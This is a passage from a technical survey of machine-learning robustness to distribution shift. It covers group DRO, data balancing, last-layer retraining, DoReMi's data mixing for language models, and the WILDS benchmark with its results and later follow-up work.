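The method still needs group labels on a validation set, the data a developer uses to choose settings such as the length of training. When Liu and colleagues chose the settings by average accuracy instead, worst-group accuracy fell to 62.5% on Waterbirds and 40.6% on CelebA. The validation set can be small. Worst-group accuracy was still 86.9% with a tenth of the Waterbirds validation images (119), but it fell to 76.0% with half that number.

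### Simpler methods that do nearly as well

Deleting data may be enough when group labels are available. Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021), in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, cut every group down to the size of the smallest and used standard training on what was left. On Waterbirds this leaves 224 of the 4,795 images. They tried 50 combinations of settings for each method and selected the best by worst-group validation accuracy. In the fourth dataset, CivilComments, the task is to identify toxic online comments without relying on mentions of groups such as women or Muslims.

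| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 85.5% | 79.7% | 67.6% | 61.3% | 73.5% |
| Sampling groups equally often | 87.6% | 84.3% | 69.6% | 72.0% | 78.4% |
| Cutting groups to equal size | 89.1% | 85.6% | 68.9% | 71.8% | 78.8% |
| Group DRO | 87.1% | 86.9% | 78.0% | 69.9% | 80.5% |

Group DRO's lead over training on equal-sized groups comes entirely from MultiNLI. On the other three datasets, training on equal-sized groups did slightly better on average and was about seven times faster. It also depended less on regularization. When Idrissi and colleagues allowed only weak regularization, average worst-group accuracy fell by 1.5 points with equal-sized groups and by 10.3 points with group DRO. This makes sense because reweighting has little effect on a network that has memorized all its training data, whereas deleting most of the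 common examples changes the data it memorizes.

ERM's scores may be the more serious challenge. ERM trailed group DRO by 28 points on Waterbirds and 41 on CelebA in the original comparison, but the gaps shrank to 1.6 and 7.2 points after the wider search for settings. Selecting the settings by average accuracy instead lowered both methods' scores by about 15 points. Much of the benefit on the image datasets therefore seems to come from using group labels to choose a model, whatever method trained it.

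MultiNLI is different because negation words appear in only about 7% of its training pairs. A model has to learn a lot from the other 93%, and cutting every group to the size of the smallest would discard about 96% of the data. Idrissi and colleagues suggest that this balancing is too drastic for such a mild spurious correlation, which group DRO can correct while using all the data. This is a good argument for group DRO, although it rests on one dataset.

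Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) posed another challenge in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*. They train a network with ERM, then replace its last layer with one fitted on a small dataset with equal-sized groups. The last layer only weights the features extracted by the rest of the network, so fitting it takes minutes. Worst-group accuracy was 92.9% on Waterbirds, 88.3% on CelebA and 74.7% on MultiNLI, compared with published group DRO results of 91.4%, 88.9% and 77.7%. The method needs group labels only for the validation data, but it uses those data to train the last layer as well as to choose settings.

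It works because ERM networks learn to recognize the birds but give too much weight to the background. One such network's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds rose from 73.8% to 93.7% when Kirichenko and colleagues replaced the backgrounds with plain gray. The same change raised accuracy from 38.4% to 94% even for a network trained without any birds on the wrong background.

Useful features cannot always be recovered from a trained network. Kirichenko and colleagues trained on artificial images that paired a car or truck with a digit, which was much easier to recognize and always matched the label. They could not reliably recover what the network had learned about the vehicle. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) tested the method on medical data in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* They found that it can help the worst group but remains susceptible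 to spurious correlations, so a higher worst-group score does not prove that a model has stopped using the wrong feature.

### Choosing data for language models

Developers of language models train them on a mixture of sources, such as web pages, books and code, and have to choose the proportions. Xie, Pham and colleagues (2023) used group DRO to choose them in *DoReMi*, which Liang co-authored. They treated each source as a group and trained a small model with group DRO. Then they discarded the model, averaged the group weights over the run, and used these averages as the proportions for training a much larger model in the standard way.

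The original objective would not suit this task, because some text is unpredictable and has a high loss under any model. DoReMi therefore first trains an ordinary model of the same small size, then measures how much worse the group DRO model does on each source. A source gains weight when the ordinary model predicts it better than the group DRO model does, since this indicates that the group DRO model still has something to learn from it. Xie and colleagues did not get the same improvement when they used the plain loss.

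Xie and colleagues trained two models with 280 million parameters to choose the mix of training data for a model with 8 billion, which added 8% to the computation. The data came from the Pile, a collection of text from 22 sources. DoReMi raised the share of general web pages from 11% to 61% and cut biomedical papers from PubMed Central from 10.7% to 0.5%. The large model's loss on its worst source fell from 1.71 to 1.46, and it improved on all 22 sources, including those whose share had been reduced. Its average accuracy on five language tasks rose by 6.5 percentage points. Xie and colleagues suggest that very predictable and very random text both need few examples, which leaves more training for text in between.

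Group DRO was much less successful at training the models themselves. At 1 billion parameters, the group DRO model did worse than an ordinary model on every source. Its proportions also helped the 8-billion-parameter model less than those from the 280-million-parameter group DRO model. Xie and colleagues suspect the cause is that group DRO scales the loss on each source instead of changing how often the model trains on that source.

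### Groups that change during training

Recent work applies group DRO to post-training, the stage that turns a model that predicts text into one that follows instructions or solves problems. In *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning*, Panaganti, Liang and colleagues (2026) used it to train models on math problems (this is Zhenwen Liang of Tencent, not Percy Liang). The model attempts each problem several times, and training reinforces the successful attempts. The researchers group problems by how often the model has recently solved them, so a problem changes groups as the model improves. One version gives difficult groups more weight, and another gives them more attempts while keeping the average at four per problem.

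Both versions improved pass@8, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in eight attempts, by about 10% on average across three model sizes. For a 4-billion-parameter model, reweighting raised pass@8 from 56.3% to 63.7%. These gains are in overall performance rather than worst-group accuracy, which would be hard to interpret here because the lowest group consists of problems the model almost always fails.

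Panaganti and colleagues report worst-group accuracy only in a small study on MATH, a set of competition math problems. Accuracy on the worst group was 33.9% with standard training, 37.7% with a more conventional form of group DRO and 39.6% with their reweighting method. The conventional form therefore achieved about two-thirds of their method's improvement over standard training.

The worst group can also change when the groups stay fixed. In *Dynamic Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust LLM Post-Training*, Zang, Dong and colleagues (2026) tracked which data source had the worst smoothed loss or reward. The worst source changed an average of 41 times per 1,000 training steps when models learned from example answers, 31 times when they learned from preferences between answers and 20 times in reinforcement learning. Some of these changes may only reflect noise between sources with nearly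 equal losses.

Methods whose weights depend on the total loss so far, such as the original group DRO algorithm, have trouble when the hardest group changes often. In one run on two kinds of puzzle, the easier kind became the harder one partway through, and a sampler based on cumulative results kept favoring the kind that had been harder for some time after the change. Zang and colleagues instead give more weight to recent losses and add a bonus for sources that the model has not seen lately. Their sampler switched soon after the change and added almost nothing to the training time.

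The sampler had the highest accuracy on the worst source in five of six main comparisons. On a set of common-sense questions, a 9-billion-parameter model scored 84.9% on its worst category, compared with 77.9% when training sampled all categories equally, and its average also rose. But when an 8-billion-parameter model learned from example answers, its worst score rose from 22.1% to 24.2% while its average fell from 26.0% to 25.3%. In the one comparison the sampler lost, the winning method measured each source against a specialist model trained only on that source, much as DoReMi measures against an ordinary model. That method gained 0.9 points on the worst source but required training an extra model for each source.

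## WILDS: measuring what real changes in data cost

Group DRO protects a model against changes in the mix of groups specified in advance, but models in use also receive data from hospitals, cameras and users outside those groups. Researchers had mostly studied distribution shift with artificial datasets such as Waterbirds, and methods that work on these may fail on real shifts. Koh, Sagawa and colleagues therefore built WILDS from ten datasets whose shifts arise in practice.

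### Choosing the datasets

Each dataset in WILDS had to meet three requirements. The shift had to matter in a real application, which the researchers judged with specialists in each field. It also had to make ordinary models perform much worse. Finally, the training data had to come from several domains, such as different hospitals or cameras, with each example labeled by domain. A model trained on images from three hospitals, for example, might learn which features vary between hospitals.

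Camelyon17 tests domain generalization, the task of doing well on domains absent from the training data. The model takes a small patch of a lymph node slide and predicts whether the center contains tumor tissue. The 50 slides come from five Dutch hospitals, which stain and scan tissue differently. Three hospitals supply the training data, a fourth supplies data for choosing settings, and the fifth supplies the test data. Koh and colleagues chose the hospital with the most distinctive-looking patches as the test hospital.

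CivilComments, the set of online comments from the previous section, tests subpopulation shift, where every group in the test also appears in training. Its 16 overlapping groups consist of a toxic and a harmless group for comments mentioning each of eight identities, such as female or Muslim. The score is accuracy on the worst group. Splitting the groups by toxicity makes it possible to detect a model that is equally accurate overall on comments about two religions but wrongly flags harmless comments about only one of them.

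FMoW combines both problems. The model classifies satellite images into 62 types of building or land use. It trains on images from before 2013 and is tested on images from 2016 onward. Its score is its accuracy in whichever of five world regions it does worst.

### Separating the shift from the difficulty

Comparing a model's score on new data from its training domains with its score on the target domain can overstate the effect of the shift, because the target domain may be harder in itself. In GlobalWheat, for example, a model has to find the heads of wheat plants in photos of fields, with training photos from Europe and test photos from North America and Australia. Densely packed wheat heads are hard to tell apart, so a region with dense planting would produce low scores even for a model trained there.

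Write A(S→T) for the accuracy of a model trained on source data S and tested on target data T, and let M be a mixture of the two. Then

A(S→S) − A(S→T) = [A(S→S) − A(M→T)] + [A(M→T) − A(S→T)]

The left-hand bracket reflects the difference in difficulty, and the right-hand one reflects the effect of the shift. To estimate them, Koh and colleagues added half the GlobalWheat test photos to the training set, removed the same number of European photos, and tested on the other half. The model trained only on European photos scored 77.1% on European photos and 49.6% on the remaining test photos, a gap of 27.5 points. The model trained on the mixture scored 63.3% on those test photos. By this measure, the shift accounted for 13.7 points of the gap, and harder photos accounted for the other 13.8.

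The gap between the European model and the mixed one varied greatly by location. At one Canadian site, the European model did almost as well (77.1% against 78.3%), but on one set of photos from Arizona it scored 17.9% against 48.9%. Even the mixed model scored only 34.7% on another Arizona set, where leaves hid some of the wheat heads.

Training on a mixture may understate the drop in performance, because the model has to fit both kinds of data and sees fewer target examples than a model trained only on the target. Training only on the target would be a better comparison, but none of the ten datasets has enough target data for it. Some don't have enough for a mixture either, so the ID scores below come from several kinds of comparison. All the models use ERM.

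| Dataset | Task | What changes | Score | ID | OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| iWildCam | Identify animals in photos | Camera | Macro F1 | 47.0 | 31.0 |
| Camelyon17 | Detect tumor tissue | Hospital | Accuracy | 93.2% | 70.3% |
| RxRx1 | Identify how cells were treated | Laboratory batch | Accuracy | 39.8% | 29.9% |
| OGB-MolPCBA | Predict molecules' biological activity | Molecular structure | Average precision | 34.4% | 27.2% |
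| GlobalWheat | Find wheat heads | Place and time | Accuracy | 63.3% | 49.6% |
| CivilComments | Detect toxic comments | Identity mentioned | Worst-group accuracy | 92.2% | 56.0% |
| FMoW | Classify land use | Year and region | Worst-region accuracy | 48.6% | 32.3% |
| PovertyMap | Estimate wealth from satellite images | Country | Correlation, lower of urban and rural | 0.60 | 0.45 |
| Amazon | Predict star ratings | Reviewer | Accuracy at the 10th percentile of reviewers | 71.9% | 53.8% |
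| Py150 | Complete computer code | Codebase | Accuracy on method and class names | 75.4% | 67.9% |

Macro F1 gives rare species the same weight as common ones. The iWildCam comparison uses new photos from the training cameras. This is reasonable because the researchers randomly assigned 323 cameras to training and test sets, so the two sets should be about equally hard.

The Camelyon17 figure of 93.2% also comes from the training hospitals, and with only one test hospital, differences in difficulty between hospitals cannot average out. To check how much this matters, Koh and colleagues moved one slide from the test hospital into the training data. Accuracy on the hospital's other nine slides rose from 71.0% to 82.9%, so the shift accounts for at least half the gap, and probably more, because one slide provides very little training data.

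The 36-point gap on CivilComments is harder to interpret because the ID score is average accuracy over all comments, and the groups are too small to train a separate model on each. Some of the gap may also be due to annotators disagreeing more often about comments that mention certain identities.

On FMoW, the shift in time created a gap between Africa and the other regions. On new images from the training years, the model classified 69.1% of African images correctly, a higher rate than in Asia, Europe or the Americas. On images from 2016 onward, accuracy fell to 32.3% in Africa but stayed above 55% in every other region. A shortage of African training images cannot fully explain the drop, because Oceania had the fewest images and had no similar drop. A test that varied only the region or only the year would have missed most of the drop in Africa.

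### Choosing settings without seeing the test

WILDS provides a separate out-of-distribution (OOD) validation set for choosing settings such as the learning rate and when to stop training. In Camelyon17, this set comes from a fourth hospital. If developers chose settings by accuracy on the test hospital, that hospital would no longer be unseen, while using the training hospitals could favor a model that relies on their stains.

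Settings chosen using data from the training hospitals gave 98.7% accuracy at those hospitals and 65.8% at the test hospital. Settings chosen using data from the fourth hospital gave 93.2% and 70.3%. On five other datasets, the choice of data changed out-of-distribution scores by at most 1.2 points.

Accuracy on the validation hospital is still an imperfect guide to accuracy on the test hospital. Koh and colleagues trained the Camelyon17 model ten times, changing only the random seed. Accuracy on the test hospital had a standard deviation of 6.4 points, twice that on the validation hospital. Some runs did well on both, but nobody could have reliably identified them without the test data. A three-point gain over ERM in a single run on Camelyon17 is therefore very weak evidence that a new method is better.

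### Training methods that rarely helped

Koh and colleagues compared ERM with group DRO and two methods meant to learn features shared by all domains. CORAL penalizes differences between domains in the average values of a network's features and in how the features vary together. If one hospital's dark stain produces high values for some feature, CORAL pushes the network to make that feature's average similar across hospitals. IRM (invariant risk minimization) penalizes features for which the best final classifier differs between domains. If dark tissue suggests a tumor at one hospital but not at another, the best classifiers for the two hospitals give darkness different weights, so IRM discourages the network from using it.

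| Dataset | ERM | CORAL | IRM | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iWildCam (macro F1) | 31.0 | 32.8 | 15.1 | 23.9 |
| Camelyon17 | 70.3% | 59.5% | 64.2% | 68.4% |
| FMoW (worst region) | 32.3% | 31.7% | 30.0% | 30.8% |
| CivilComments (worst group) | 56.0% | 65.6% | 66.3% | 70.0% |

These methods clearly beat ERM only on CivilComments, and much simpler training did almost as well there. Toxic comments are a minority, and showing the model equal numbers of toxic and harmless comments raised worst-group accuracy to 69.2%. The gains from CORAL and IRM came from similar balancing, which the researchers had built into their implementations of both methods.

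Group DRO's poor results elsewhere are less surprising. Its guarantee covers only mixtures of the training groups, and a new hospital is not a mixture of the old ones. The training hospital with the highest loss may be difficult for reasons unrelated to the new hospital.

CORAL and IRM are meant to work on unseen domains, but features that match across three hospitals may not match at a fourth. CORAL did slightly better than ERM on the validation hospital (86.2% against 84.9%) and much worse on the test hospital. Their penalties can also stop a model from learning the task. On the molecule dataset, average precision on the training data was 36.1% with ERM, 20.0% with CORAL and 15.9% with IRM.

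The comparison somewhat favors ERM, because Koh and colleagues tuned most settings for ERM and reused them for the other methods. They did use early stopping, without which group DRO has little effect on a large network. More tuning might have narrowed some of the differences, but it seems unlikely to make these methods a general solution.

### Shifts that did no harm

WILDS cannot show how often real shifts lower performance, because Koh and colleagues left out datasets where performance hardly fell. One was a driving dataset in which a model reports whether an image contains objects such as cars, bicycles and traffic lights. A model trained on images from New York was 87.9% accurate on new images from New York and 86.9% accurate on images from California. Another model, trained on a mix of daytime and other images, did slightly better when the test contained no daytime images. Earlier studies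 of the same data found that darkness does lower the performance of models that must draw a box around each object or outline it, so the drop depends on the task as well as the shift.

They also rejected data on police stops in New York, where a model predicts whether a pedestrian has a weapon. Its precision, the share of pedestrians flagged as armed who had a weapon, was much lower for Black pedestrians than for white ones. Training only on stops of Black pedestrians did not help, so the researchers attributed the disparity to noisier data, possibly a result of biased policing, rather than distribution shift. Group DRO would probably not have helped either.

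### Adding unlabeled data

In *Extending the WILDS Benchmark for Unsupervised Adaptation*, Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2021) added 14.5 million unlabeled examples to eight of the datasets, in many cases from the test domains, and kept the labeled data and evaluation metrics the same. Unlabeled data is often easier to obtain than labeled data. Hospitals, for example, accumulate slides faster than pathologists can label them.

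The unlabeled data clearly helped on only two datasets. On Camelyon17, randomly altering the colors and shapes in training images had already raised ERM's accuracy from 70.8% to 82.0%. SwAV first trains a network on unlabeled images to treat altered versions of the same image alike, then trains it on the labeled ones. It reached 91.4%, only a point below its accuracy on the training hospitals. On FMoW, the best method was Noisy Student, in which one model labels the unlabeled images and another learns from those labels. It raised worst-region accuracy from 34.8% to 37.8%.

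No method beat ERM on iWildCam, where the unlabeled photos came from cameras other than the test cameras. Most methods made wealth estimates and molecule predictions worse, and none made a clear difference on the two text datasets. Yet when Sagawa and colleagues gave ERM the true labels for the extra images, its score rose from 32.2 to 44.0 on iWildCam and from 34.8% to 58.7% on FMoW. The images contained useful information that the methods failed to extract without labels.

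Altering colors suits Camelyon17 because images from different hospitals differ mainly in their stains. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) reports a similar pattern for a method that learns how images vary between domains and trains the classifier to ignore that variation. The method improved accuracy substantially on Camelyon17, by varying color and brightness, but by only about one point on FMoW, where new buildings and different land use are much harder to imitate by editing an image.

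### When ordinary accuracy predicts OOD accuracy

A model that does better than another on familiar data often does better on unfamiliar data too. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, tested this with more than 3,000 models, from simple classifiers to large neural networks. On many shifts, the models fell close to a straight line once the researchers rescaled both accuracies:

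Φ⁻¹(OOD accuracy) ≈ a · Φ⁻¹(ID accuracy) + b

Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. It stretches the scale near 100%, where each extra point is harder to gain. If a is 0.7 and b is 0, a model with 90% ID accuracy has about 82% OOD accuracy, and one with 99% has about 95%.

On FMoW, the line explained 98% of the variation among 162 models. Changing the architecture, training time or amount of data moved models along the line but not off it. A new method may therefore get a higher OOD score just because it produces a better model in general, so WILDS asks researchers to report both in-distribution and OOD scores.

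Miller and colleagues proved that such a line appears in a simple setting where each class is a round cloud of points and the shift pushes the clouds in a random direction. In a space with many dimensions, a random push has almost no effect on a classifier chosen without knowledge of the push. But an attacker who knows the classifier can choose the most damaging push, so the line is not evidence of robustness to adversarial examples.

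Camelyon17 does not show a linear relationship between ID and OOD accuracy either. Models with 95% ID accuracy scored anywhere from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95% on the test hospital. The linear relationship also weakened when the researchers added certain kinds of noise to ordinary photos. A developer who doesn't know which kind of shift to expect cannot safely infer OOD accuracy from ID accuracy.

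### How fine-tuning can damage a good model

Liang's group found another exception in models pretrained on a large dataset and then adapted to a task. *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2022) compared full fine-tuning, which updates the whole network, with linear probing, which trains only a new last layer. Averaged over ten shifts, including one from FMoW, fine-tuning had higher ID accuracy (85% against 83%) but lower OOD accuracy (59% against 66%).

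For example, suppose the right answer is 2x₁ + 2x₂, and pretraining has produced the feature x₁ + x₂. In the training data for the new task, x₂ is always zero. Linear probing learns to multiply the feature by 2, which is correct for every input.

Fine-tuning changes the feature and the multiplier together. If the multiplier starts at zero and the training steps are very small, the feature ends up as about 1.6x₁ + x₂ and the multiplier as about 1.25. The prediction is then 2x₁ + 1.25x₂, which is right for all the training data but wrong whenever x₂ is not zero. Because x₂ is always zero in the training data, fine-tuning never adjusts its coefficient in the feature to match the other changes.

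Kumar and colleagues proved a general version of this for two-layer linear networks. To avoid the problem, they train the last layer first and then fine-tune the whole network. In the example, the multiplier is already 2 when fine-tuning begins, so no error remains and the feature stays intact. On the ten real shifts, this two-step method beat ordinary fine-tuning by about 10 points OOD and 1 point ID, with little extra computation. The problem arises when the pretrained features are good and the shift is large. With poorer features or a small shift, ordinary fine-tuning can do better than linear probing.

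### WILDS in 2026

Researchers still use the WILDS datasets, often with the same kinds of models as the original experiments. *Transfer Calibrated Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) reports a new run of the standard Camelyon17 model, with 96.6% accuracy on the training hospitals and 78.7% and 67.3% on the two others. *Learning domain-invariant features through channel-level sparsification for Out-Of Distribution Generalization* (2026) trains models from scratch on Camelyon17 and iWildCam so that pretraining does not affect the results. *Chaos Is a LADDER* (2026) uses iWildCam and FMoW to test another method for unseen domains. These experiments help compare training methods, but they do not show how well the best available models would perform.

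*Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* (2026) comes closer by testing CLIP, a model that OpenAI pretrained on images and captions from the internet. CLIP did poorly on iWildCam and FMoW without further training, and fine-tuning improved it substantially. The paper's method, which uses interpretable features to guide fine-tuning, had the best OOD score on both datasets. But fine-tuning can raise ID and OOD scores together without narrowing the gap between them. Camelyon17 remains the clearest case of a narrowed gap, which SwAV achieved in 2021 using unlabeled slides from the test hospital.

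CLIP also dates from 2021, so it is a poor guide to the strongest models of 2026. Those models would be hard to test on WILDS because its datasets have been public for years. Their training data, drawn from much of the internet, may already include the hospital images, camera photos and comments that are supposed to be new to them.
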